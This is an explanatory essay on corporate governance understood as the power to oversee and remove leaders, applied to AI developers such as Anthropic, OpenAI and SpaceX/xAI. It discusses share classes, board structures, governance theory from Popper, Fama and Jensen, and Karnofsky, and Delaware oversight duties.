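# Governance as oversight and removal: checks on power inside organisations and AI developers

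## Boards, shareholders and executives in an AI company

Corporate governance is the set of offices, votes and legal duties that determine who runs a company, who oversees them and who can replace them. The subject developed around ordinary businesses, where the main worry was owners' money. It now also matters to people who study artificial intelligence, because a small number of companies, called AI developers, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and decide when to release them. One account of governance treats the power to oversee and replace leaders as its core. Judging that account requires knowing which offices a company has, who fills them and who can remove the people in them.

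### The ordinary chain of removal

Shareholders own a company's stock. They elect its directors, usually at an annual meeting, and can vote them out. The directors together form the board, which appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive directs the staff, mostly through other executives, and can dismiss employees.

Shareholders who have lost faith in the chief executive cannot dismiss them directly and have to elect directors who will. The same limit applies to the trust that elects part of the board of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It can act only through the directors it elects.

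How quickly shareholders can replace a board's majority depends on how often seats come up for election. Large American companies have mostly moved this century to electing every director every year, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The older alternative is a staggered board, where only some directors face election each year. If a board has nine directors and three face election each year, shareholders who want a new majority can win three seats at the first meeting and three at the second, so the old majority keeps control for a year after losing its first vote.

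One person often holds more than one of these offices. Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board at SpaceX. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. A board whose members also manage the company is partly judging its own work, so stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Nasdaq exempts any "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and both SpaceX and Anthropic fall under this exemption.

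Formal authority is the right to make a decision under law, a charter or a contract. People who have it may lack effective authority, which is the ability to make the decision hold in practice. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back in the job within a week.

### Fiduciary duty and the principal-agent problem

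Board elections are occasional, and fiduciary duty provides some protection between them. It is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. American company law divides a director's duty into care (learning the relevant facts and deciding with attention) and loyalty (keeping private interests out of the decision). In an ordinary company, directors owe both duties to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue over a breach. But judges rarely overturn a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake.

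Directors' duty to shareholders constrains them most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached that duty because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

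Fiduciary duty is one answer to a broader difficulty that economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal needs a task done, and an agent does it. The problem arises only when the agent both knows more than the principal and wants something different. If they share the same aims, the agent will use private knowledge well, and if the principal can see everything, they will notice when an agent with other aims acts against their interests.

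Those who hold the power of removal in a company usually know less than the people they can remove. Shareholders know less than directors, directors less than the chief executive, and the chief executive less than the engineers. In a hypothetical case, staff at an AI developer run safety tests on a new model and get mixed results. The chief executive, whose wealth and reputation depend on launching before a competitor, gives the board a two-page summary that calls the results acceptable. The directors cannot tell from the summary whether the tests went well or the chief executive's wish to launch biased the assessment. They could pay for an outside review, question the engineers themselves, or make clear that they would dismiss the chief executive over a misleading summary. Each option takes money, time or goodwill, and the threat of dismissal is ineffective if the board never learns that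 a summary was misleading.

Companies also try to bring executives' aims closer to those of shareholders, most often by paying executives in stock so that they gain when shareholders do. This helps only if the shareholders' interest is the one the company ought to serve.

### Share classes

Shareholders elect directors, but how many votes each shareholder has depends on the types of stock the company issues. If there is only one type, someone who owns a tenth of the company casts a tenth of the votes. A company can also issue several share classes, which are types of stock with their own voting and economic rights. Founder-led technology companies often have two. Facebook listed with such a structure in 2012, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

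Companies with two classes of shares often give one class ten votes per share and the other class one. If *f* is the fraction of all shares that carry ten votes, the holders of those shares have a majority when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than one eleventh. A founder who owns all the ten-vote shares can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined with a little over 9 per cent of the stock.

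A class of shares can also carry the right to fill particular board seats, whatever the other shareholders prefer. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, combines this right with extra votes per share. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells stock to the public, Class B shares have ten votes each and their holders separately elect a majority of the directors. Musk holds most of Class B. Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter that the two provisions reinforce each other and give Musk control over the election of the entire board (CII, 2026).

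Anthropic went further and created five classes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their votes:

- Class A, the stock on sale to the public, has one vote per share.
- Class N, which goes mainly to business partners, generally has no vote.
- Class E gives employees a vote on a few limited matters.
- Class T generally elects and removes the majority of the directors and has no other general vote.
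- Class F has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and belongs to a company that the seven co-founders set up.

Classes E, T and F give their holders no share of the profits.

Class F has no fixed number of votes. If all the other voting shares cast *V* votes, Class F counts for (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *V*, slightly more than *V*. When the company sells new voting stock, *V* rises and the weight of Class F rises with it, so fundraising does not dilute the founders' Class F vote. Share ownership is therefore a poor guide to control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder was to own about 3.2 per cent of Class A after the offering. Class A as a whole carries just under half of the total vote, so those holdings give each founder 1.6 per cent of it.

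Founders defend unequal votes by arguing that they understand the company's purpose and can pursue it through years when the market would prefer something else. Anthropic makes this argument in its filing, describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors answer that the same votes protect founders who are wrong. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Meta, Facebook's parent, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such matters at its annual meetings. The case shows that shareholders sometimes press the concerns of people outside the company and that a founder with most of the votes can ignore them, though one case cannot show that equal votes would have changed Meta's conduct.

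### Nonprofit boards and the public benefit corporation

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It can earn a surplus but cannot pay it out to owners, and in many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their own successors. Without shareholders, directors are free of investors who want higher profits, but they also have no electorate that could replace them if they did the job badly. Outside supervision comes mostly from the state's attorney general, who can act when a charity strays from its purpose.

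OpenAI put its commercial business under a board of this kind. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman had helped design the structure so that the company could build powerful AI away from market incentives, and the board later dismissed him.

The public benefit corporation is a milder departure from the ordinary company. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its elected directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic has had this form from early on, and OpenAI converted its commercial operations to it in October 2025. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.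 Its directors have a legal duty to consider that purpose, whereas nobody at Google had a legal duty to follow "Don't Be Evil", which the company printed in its 2004 prospectus. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have weighed Musk's suitability as an owner against the price he offered.

It is uncertain how much the public benefit corporation form changes in practice. The listed companies that have adopted it, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. The duty to balance three interests is hard to breach, since a board can defend almost any decision as a reasonable balance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people inside Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about what counts as a benefit. Delaware's statute lets shareholders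 with a large enough holding sue a board that neglects the balance, but gives no such right to the people affected.

Most importantly, shareholders of a public benefit corporation keep their power to replace its directors. The directors may reject a profitable but dangerous course, and shareholders can then elect new ones who would take it. Anthropic responded by changing who elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as a supplement to the public benefit corporation, with shares that let trustees elect a growing number of directors.

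### Why AI developers raise the question sharply

The ordinary chain of accountability exists to make executives serve shareholders. Even if every executive did exactly what shareholders would want, an AI developer could still do great damage, because most of the people harmed by a dangerous model would not be shareholders in the company.

Suppose a developer expects to earn 100 from releasing a model, but the release has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost 20,000, an expected loss of 400. Through lawsuits and lost customers, the company would bear a tenth of that loss, or 40, and outsiders the other 360. The release is worth 100 − 40 = 60 to shareholders, so a chief executive who serves them faithfully goes ahead, even though it is worth 100 − 400 = −300 to everyone together. Aligning executives more closely with shareholders does not help here and may do harm, because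 it removes the executive who might have hesitated.

The argument for paying attention to board structure in an AI company is that insiders learn first what a new model can do, and they may have to decide whether to release it before any regulator has the facts. Someone who expects regulation and liability to work for AI can still reasonably think board structure is a side issue, because governments chiefly use those tools to protect outsiders from chemical plants and airlines, and take little interest in who elects the board. But few people take part in a release decision. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final call on whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the controlling nonprofit can halt the release. He could not tell from Anthropic's prospectus who has the last word there. The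 stakes are extreme by Anthropic's own account, and Reuters notes its warnings that AI could cure cancer or kill as many as eight billion people.

Several founders took such dangers seriously enough to want their company bound to a purpose other than profit. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of the charter that commits OpenAI to developing powerful AI safely. Anthropic now warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. Such decisions cost little while safety and revenue don't conflict. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive, for instance because a competitor offers a model with fewer restrictions. Much will then depend on who chose the directors and who can replace them.

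The answers differ widely among five large AI developers. The table's OpenAI entry follows Stokel-Walker's account of the company's agreement with California's attorney general. The Anthropic and SpaceX entries come from statements the companies filed before listing, though the Associated Press adds that one of the seats attributed to Anthropic's trust also needs a board committee's consent. The Meta and Google entries give the position at the 2025 annual meetings.

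| AI developer | Who elects the board |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote |
| SpaceX/xAI | Class B shareholders elect a majority and all shareholders elect the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
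| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes |

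## What it means to define governance as oversight and removal

One account of governance reduces it to two powers, oversight and removal. Oversight means finding out what an organisation's leaders and procedures do, and judging it. Removal means taking a person out of office or ending a procedure. An organisation has governance in this sense to the extent that people other than its leaders can do both. A formal right of dismissal adds little if its holders cannot use it in practice.

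### Governance, management and regulation

Suppose an AI developer is preparing to release a new model. Its executives are managing when they set the price and launch date, and making strategy when they decide to sell to businesses and leave consumers to a competitor. Its lawyers are doing compliance work when they file a safety report that a statute requires. A company could do all of this well even if nobody had the power to dismiss its chief executive. Directors are governing when they find out whether the chief executive described the safety tests accurately, and can dismiss the chief executive or halt the release if the description was false.

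Strategy is the hardest of these to separate from governance. *How to structure a non profit board*, a collection of advice for people founding charities, contrasts a narrow view, in which the board acts as a check, with a broader one, in which directors help set the organisation's vision and overall direction. The broader view creates a problem because directors who wrote a strategy must later judge whether it failed, and they have a reason to blame the people who carried it out. Under the definition of governance as oversight and removal, management writes the plans. A board that rejects a plan is still governing, because it has judged the plan and stopped it.

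State regulation also involves watching and stopping companies, but the power belongs to public officials, who usually have to justify using it in court. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. It would let the American government halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary took a detailed case to a single federal court and showed an imminent risk that no milder measure would address. The order would lapse after 45 days. An internal body can act on much weaker evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which summarises an interview with Tyler Whitmer, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that would otherwise be permissible. The two kinds of power sometimes overlap, since OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general confirm the committee's authority.

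### Why procedures count as well as people

A faulty procedure can outlast the leader who introduced it. Suppose a developer releases any model that gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in a thousand test questions, but all the questions are in English. Its current model passes but gives dangerous answers in other languages, which nobody has checked. If the board dismisses the chief executive for an unrelated reason, the successor inherits the test, and the next model passes it too. Every employee may have acted properly, so there may be nobody whose dismissal would help.

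Although people run every procedure, power over those people is sufficient only if a new leader knows about a faulty procedure and wants to fix it. Dismissal can also be too slow, because a training run or release can go ahead while directors are still arguing about who should lead. The definition therefore includes stop authority, the right to halt a training run, release or procedure. Stop authority is not enough without power over people, because a chief executive who keeps the job after a halted release can try again with a slightly different one.

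### Where the idea comes from

The emphasis on removal comes from political philosophy. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that most political thinkers since Plato had asked the wrong question, "Who should rule?" Conjectures and Refutations' *Who should be helped/hurt?* (2013) summarises his objection that this question presupposes somebody should have the final say, although any person or group can be mistaken. Popper asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued democracy because it goes a long way towards solving that problem peacefully, according to NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy* (2023). In his view, voters may well choose a fool, and the merit of elections is that voters can later remove the fool without bloodshed.

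Popper thought that even radicals had kept Plato's question of who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an essay in The Economist, he wrote that Marx still asked whether the workers or the capitalists should rule. The question is also common in arguments about AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Sam Altman to decide how much risk the public should accept, and calls for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of developers and national governments, should slow the technology's development. Both address legitimacy, which the definition largely ignores. Overseers could be very good at detecting and dismissing bad leaders without representing anybody. Popper would reply that an elected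 or randomly chosen assembly can also be wrong, so someone must still be able to limit what it does.

Popper's criterion fits companies imperfectly. Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016), which sets out his view, questions the assumption that ultimate power has to lie somewhere and says that the best societies spread it widely among competing centres. Company law, by contrast, places a good deal of power in one body, the board. Popper also gave limits on power as much weight as dismissal. He called checks and balances the fundamental problem of political theory, in a passage that Belangia's *Plato contra Popper on ‘Who should rule?’* quotes in order to defend Plato against it. Plato's defenders have a point, because a company that wants to follow Popper must still choose who will hold the power of removal.

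The economists Fama and Jensen reached a similar arrangement. Their paper *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) divides a decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing what to do, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring the results and rewarding or penalising the people responsible. Fama and Jensen called initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. They argued that the same people should not have both decision management and decision control when they do not bear most of the financial consequences. The board is at the top of decision control. It ratifies and monitors important decisions, and it hires, pays and dismisses the top managers. Fama and Jensen found the same separation in large professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits.

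At an AI developer, a research team might propose releasing a model, a safety committee approve it, engineers deploy it, and the board review the incidents that follow. If the chief executive both pushes for the release and gives the final approval, initiation and ratification are no longer separate. The case for separating them applies well to AI developers, since outsiders bear most of the damage from a dangerous model and the people deciding bear little. But the theory's optimism is less well supported here. Fama and Jensen argued that such structures survive because competition favours organisations that deliver what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs. Such competition gives a company a reason to protect investors, who would otherwise demand a higher return, but little reason to protect people who are neither its investors nor its customers.

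Holden Karnofsky's *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* is less formal and closer to how boards behave. It draws on his time on several nonprofit boards and his dealings with many others as a grantmaker. He thinks work goes best when one person has the power to do it, pays close attention to it, is clearly responsible for it and faces consequences if it goes badly. A nonprofit board has all the power but little of the other three. Its members may spend a few hours a year on an organisation they barely know, it is unclear which of them is responsible for what, and only the other directors can remove them.

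Karnofsky's remedy is to narrow the board's job. He thinks its first duty is to evaluate the chief executive, and he judges directors mainly by whether they would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, this would serve the mission. He borrows a traffic-light scheme from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Green means the chief executive decides and the board advises. Red means the board knows it needs someone new. Yellow means directors have doubts, and they should agree on what would settle them and by when, because a chief executive under indefinite suspicion cannot run the company properly.

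Karnofsky adds three duties that continue even at green. Directors should not defer to the chief executive on agreements that would reduce the board's own powers, on large irreversible risks, or on who joins and leaves the board. All three protect the power of removal, since a board that has signed away its authority, or let the chief executive pick its members, may be unable to act when it needs to. Karnofsky had no experience of for-profit boards and guessed that about half of his advice would apply to them. The advice applies most directly to the OpenAI Foundation.

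### The argument and its weak points

The case for putting oversight and removal at the centre rests on four premises:

1. Whoever selects leaders will sometimes choose badly.
2. Power and incentives change how people behave in office.
3. Someone other than the leader can detect the resulting faults.
4. Removal costs less than the harm it prevents.

The first premise is mostly uncontroversial. If a board has a nine in ten chance of choosing well each time, the chance that five successive choices are all good is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. But the same fallible people usually decide whom to dismiss, and they may remove a good leader by mistake. They have better evidence by then, because they can judge the leader's record in office instead of relying on interviews and references. Still, every dismissal requires another selection, so the premise is no reason to take less care over appointments.

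The second premise draws on a long tradition of research on large companies. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists the problems that follow when managers run a company that others own: self-dealing, low effort, perquisites, and excessive growth and diversification. It also shows that scholars disagreed about the remedy. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who documented the separation of ownership from control in 1932, relied mainly on law, while Michael Jensen and William Meckling emphasised private mechanisms in 1976. The listed problems are all conflicts between managers and shareholders, so they do not include the harm an AI developer can do to outsiders.

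In *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson challenged the premise that managers are self-interested. They argued that some managers identify with their organisation and get more satisfaction from serving it than from enriching themselves. They called such managers stewards, and argued that performance is best when owners trust a manager who deserves it. If owners police a steward closely, the steward feels betrayed and may start to behave like the self-interested agent they feared. But a manager who turns out to be self-interested will exploit their trust.

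This is a serious objection to intrusive control. It weakens the case for removal much less, because owners can leave a good chief executive alone for years and still keep the right to dismiss a bad one. Hoffman's green light works this way. Stewardship theory also gives owners no sure way to tell in advance which kind of manager they have, and misplaced trust is more dangerous when a manager could do more harm. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, made this argument in November 2026 on Decoder, a podcast from The Verge. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports her saying that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and that she therefore wants different structures and more people involved, with more perspectives. She has an interest in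 defending her vote, but her argument does not depend on whether Altman deserved dismissal, and it would apply equally to a chief executive whom everyone admired. Involving more people would not be enough, though, if none of them could overrule the chief executive.

The third premise is the most doubtful of the four. Karnofsky reports that directors often know almost nothing about the organisation, while employees who know far more find the board intimidating and keep quiet. He suggests appointing one director to talk to staff in confidence and another to interview the people who report to the chief executive, but concedes that employees hold back even when promised anonymity. Faults may also not show up in the accounts. A nonprofit can raise plenty of money while failing at its mission, and an AI developer can earn record revenue from a model with a dangerous flaw. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster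 SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that while she was on OpenAI's board she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Detection need not depend on directors alone. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written as he joined the Safety and Security Committee, Christiano (2026) said that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This helps with faults that appear in public, but less with decisions about an unreleased model, where the only evidence may be inside the company.

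One objection to the fourth premise is that some organisations cannot survive losing their leader. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Nonprofit boards are weird* pointed out that many begin as one person's mission and may continue for a while without the founder, then die. The commenter thought the board's duty in such cases might be to close the organisation in an orderly way if its donors would want that, and otherwise to support the founder or stay neutral. The commenter also disputed Karnofsky's claim that only the board holds a chief executive to account, since large funders often investigate small charities thoroughly and have great power over them. Large AI developers have more executives who could take over than a small charity does, but resistance from staff and investors may make the change harder.

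The drawbacks of removal also have to be weighed against the harm it can still prevent. Dismissing a chief executive after a disastrous release punishes that person and may deter the next one, but it does not undo the release. Karnofsky wants boards to look out for irreversible risks for this reason, because replacing the chief executive does not help if the organisation has already collapsed. For an AI developer, the right to halt a release beforehand is therefore at least as important as the right to dismiss someone afterwards.

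### Broader definitions

The best-known official definition of corporate governance is wider than oversight and removal. The Cadbury Report, which a British committee published in 1992 after a series of company failures, called it "the system by which companies are directed and controlled". Under the report, a board's responsibilities included setting strategic aims, providing the leadership to achieve them, supervising management and reporting to shareholders. By this standard, a board governs well when it steers its company away from a foolish acquisition, even if it never dismisses anyone.

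The narrower definition covers that board's refusal to approve the acquisition, but not the better idea that the directors supplied themselves. However, it makes failures of accountability easier to see. If a founder with most of the votes directed an AI developer very well, the company could look well governed by the Cadbury wording for as long as that lasted. But it would have a serious weakness under the narrower definition from the first day, because nobody could remove the founder if they started to direct it badly.

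Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout offered a different account in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999). Employees learn skills that are useful at only one company, lenders commit money and shareholders buy stock. Each group then risks the others taking more than their share of what they produce together. In Blair and Stout's view, all of these groups give up control to the board so that it can mediate their disputes and divide the gains. Directors can do this only if no single group commands them. Easy removal by shareholders would be a defect on this view, because the board would start deciding disputes in the shareholders' favour.

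An AI developer's directors may need that kind of protection from shareholders if they are to put public safety ahead of a profitable release. This protection is compatible with a strong power to dismiss the chief executive, so the two theories conflict only over control of the directors themselves. Directors whom nobody can dismiss may be lazy or mistaken for years, and Blair and Stout's theory explains why directors need freedom from each group better than it explains what should happen when they misuse that freedom.

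### Two invented organisations

An extreme case can test whether governance requires the power of removal as well as oversight. A hypothetical AI developer has a council whose members attend every meeting, read every test result and can question any engineer, but cannot dismiss anyone or halt anything. Tests show that a new model helps users break into computer networks. The council writes a careful memo against releasing it, but the chief executive reads the memo and releases the model anyway.

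The council's knowledge still has some value. A well-meaning chief executive might have changed course after reading the memo, and people often behave better when others are watching. Council members could also resign and go to a regulator or a newspaper. But the council's knowledge can restrain a determined chief executive only if someone else, such as a court or a large customer, can penalise them.

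Suppose an organisation called Birch has a single trustee, who can dismiss any executive or halt any release by signing a letter, but who receives no reports and may not speak to staff. Suppose also that one in five available chief executives would be bad. If the trustee dismisses the current one without evidence, the successor is just as likely to be bad, so Birch bears the expense of replacing its chief executive and on average gains nothing. The threat of dismissal doesn't improve anyone's behaviour either, since the trustee cannot observe it. The power to halt releases depends less on information. The trustee could prevent every dangerous release by halting all releases, but Birch would lose the useful ones too.

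Real boards rarely know so little, though OpenAI's directors came to feel they were in a similar position in 2023. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that the four directors who dismissed Altman had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

In a simple model, the chance that overseers correct a serious fault is *d* × *r*, where *d* is the chance that they detect it and *r* is the chance that, once they have detected it, they can make a removal or a halt hold. Alder has *d* = 1 and *r* = 0, while Birch has *d* = 0 and *r* = 1, so the chance is zero at both. At a mediocre company with one half for each, it is a quarter. An equal increase helps more when made to the smaller factor. For example, if *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2, the overseers correct 18 per cent of serious faults. Detecting every fault would raise that only to 20 per cent, whereas increasing *r* to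 0.3 would raise it to 27 per cent.

In practice the two chances affect each other. Overseers who can show staff and investors exactly what they found will more easily make a dismissal hold, so better information can raise *r* as well as *d*.

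## Oversight and the information it depends on

Overseers depend on information that comes mostly from the people they oversee. At a typical company, the chief executive's staff prepare the papers for each board meeting and choose which test results, incidents and disagreements to include. Directors who are likely to act on bad news give executives a reason to leave it out, so the strictest overseers may not be the best informed.

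### Why a strict board may learn less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) models this problem formally. In the model, the chief executive welcomes advice from directors because it makes the company more valuable and takes no decision away from management. Monitoring is less welcome because it may lead the board to impose a project that the chief executive does not want. Directors advise and monitor better when they know more, and they rely on the chief executive for facts about the company.

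Events in the model run in this order:

1. Shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board. They choose how independent the board will be, and a more independent board monitors harder.
2. The company must pick one project from many. With probability *c*, only the chief executive learns an important fact about the options, and can tell the board or keep quiet.
3. The directors gather some information of their own and decide how hard to monitor.
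4. With probability *π*, monitoring succeeds and the board imposes the project it prefers. Otherwise the chief executive keeps the choice and hears the board's advice.

A chief executive who shares information with the board can expect better advice later, but sharing it also shows directors what the alternatives are and makes them more likely to take over the decision. Once the board is independent enough, the chief executive's fear of losing control outweighs the value of the advice, and the chief executive withholds the information.

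An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a chief executive gains 2 from advice based on the full facts if they keep control of the decision, and loses 10 if the board takes over. If a lenient board hears the facts, its chance of taking over rises from 5 to 10 per cent. Speaking up then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and an expected gain of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the chief executive speaks up. With a strict board, the chance rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The expected loss is now 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the expected gain is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the chief executive says nothing. The strict board still takes over twice as often as the lenient one, 20 per cent of the time against 10, but it decides without knowing the important fact.

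Adams and Ferreira doubted that directors could solve the problem by punishing a chief executive who withholds information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. Sometimes the chief executive has nothing to tell them, which directors cannot distinguish from concealment. Shareholders may therefore do better to elect a friendlier board that receives more information, even though it interferes less.

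If a stricter board raises the chance that a removal or halt will hold (*r*) from 0.5 to 0.9, but frightens executives so much that the chance of detecting a serious fault (*d*) drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance of correction falls from 40 to 27 per cent.

This is a reason to worry about strict boards at AI developers, but it does little to justify friendly ones, because Adams and Ferreira judged boards by their value to shareholders. Shareholders profit when a well-advised chief executive picks better projects, but people outside the company gain little from good advice if the directors would let a dangerous release go ahead anyway.

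The result also depends on the same people both advising and monitoring the chief executive. Several European countries divide the two jobs between a management board and a supervisory board. In the model, a chief executive can then be frank with advisers without giving information to the people who might overrule a decision, and greater independence no longer harms shareholders. Adams and Ferreira suggested that the audit committee of an American or British board does part of a supervisory board's work. But dividing the jobs makes executives franker only with their advisers, so the monitors still need another source of information.

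It is also hard to infer from directors' formal status how strict they are. Adams (2009) surveyed a large number of directors about their work as advisers and monitors, and their answers suggested that directors differ in how they see their role.

### When outside directors help

American regulators relied heavily on outside directors, who do not work for the company and have no close ties to it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals, required the audit committees of listed companies to consist entirely of independent directors. New stock exchange rules then required most listed companies to have an independent majority on the whole board. The share of boards with a majority of outsiders rose from about 76 per cent in 2000 to 94 per cent by 2005.

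Researchers had struggled to find out whether outside directors improve a company's performance. A company may add outsiders because it is in trouble, and a simple comparison would then make the outsiders look like the cause. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids this problem by comparing companies that the new rules forced to change their boards with companies that already met the requirements. The comparison let the researchers estimate the effect of outsiders added because of the rules rather than the company's own results.

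The 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues covered 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, of which 36 per cent did not meet the new requirements in 2000. The researchers classed a company as hard for an outsider to understand if few financial analysts forecast its earnings, their forecasts missed by a wide margin, and they disagreed widely with each other.

Adding outsiders made no difference on average. That average concealed two opposite effects, which the draft reports for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outsiders on the board:

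| Cost of information to outsiders | Return on assets | Tobin's Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1.6 percentage points higher | 11% higher |
| High | 2.2 percentage points lower | 17.8% lower |

Return on assets is a year's profit as a share of what the company owns, and Tobin's Q compares the company's market value with the book value of its assets. The published study reports the same pattern, with gains where information was easy to get and losses where it was hard to get.

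Outsiders can harm a company because they have votes. A poorly informed majority may reject a good project or approve a bad one that better-informed insiders would have refused. Duchin and colleagues also allowed for chief executives who keep outsiders off the board to protect their own freedom. A rule that forces outsiders onto the board corrects this if they can easily inform themselves, but if they cannot, insiders may have been running the board for a good reason, and the rule makes the company worse.

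The design is much better than a plain comparison of boards, but it isn't an experiment. Sarbanes-Oxley also changed financial disclosure and the oversight of accounting, among other things, in the same years, and those reforms may have affected companies that had to change their boards differently from other companies. Some new outside directors may also have been independent mainly on paper. Wintoki and Xi (2019), a study of executives' networks, found that companies responded to the rules by replacing insiders with friendly outside directors.

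Profit and market value are also poor measures of what outsiders would contribute at an AI developer, where the concern is damage to the public. Analysts' forecasts don't measure how hard it is to understand a model's dangers. A famous listed developer could have dozens of analysts predicting its revenue accurately while nobody outside its safety team knew how its newest model behaved. By the study's measure, information about the company would be easy to get, but a director trying to judge a release would find the relevant information very hard to get. As the study found at other companies, adding independent directors at an AI developer probably does little good, and may do harm, unless they have a practical way to learn what the insiders know.

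### The legal minimum

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to try to stay informed. Its Court of Chancery set out this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company, and its Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reasonable system for reporting to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Either failure counts as bad faith and a breach of the duty of loyalty, which is more serious than carelessness.

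In early 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through the plants of the ice cream maker Blue Bell and got into its products, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled everything it had sold, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then had to accept new investment on terms that were costly to its existing shareholders. One of them sued, alleging that managers had received warnings about food safety during a crucial period and that none of these warnings had reached the board. According to his complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for discussing food safety and no rule about when managers had to tell directors of a problem.

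The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, reasoning that the shareholder was really attacking how well Blue Bell's controls had worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) and let the case proceed. Blue Bell had some safety programmes and, according to a note on JD Supra, "nominally complied" with federal food regulations, but those programmes did nothing to inform the directors. The judges also gave weight to the company's dependence on ice cream, its only product, because it could not survive if customers stopped trusting that product to be safe.

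The decision made the duty more demanding for a company's most important risks but left the standard low. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the decision as no "sea change". The board must make a good-faith effort, which the court said means that it must "try".

In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company day to day, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Justia). Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring warnings about sexual harassment at the company. McDonald's had disciplined him for harassment in 2018 and dismissed him the next year after another incident. The judge rejected his argument that Delaware law put no such duty on officers.

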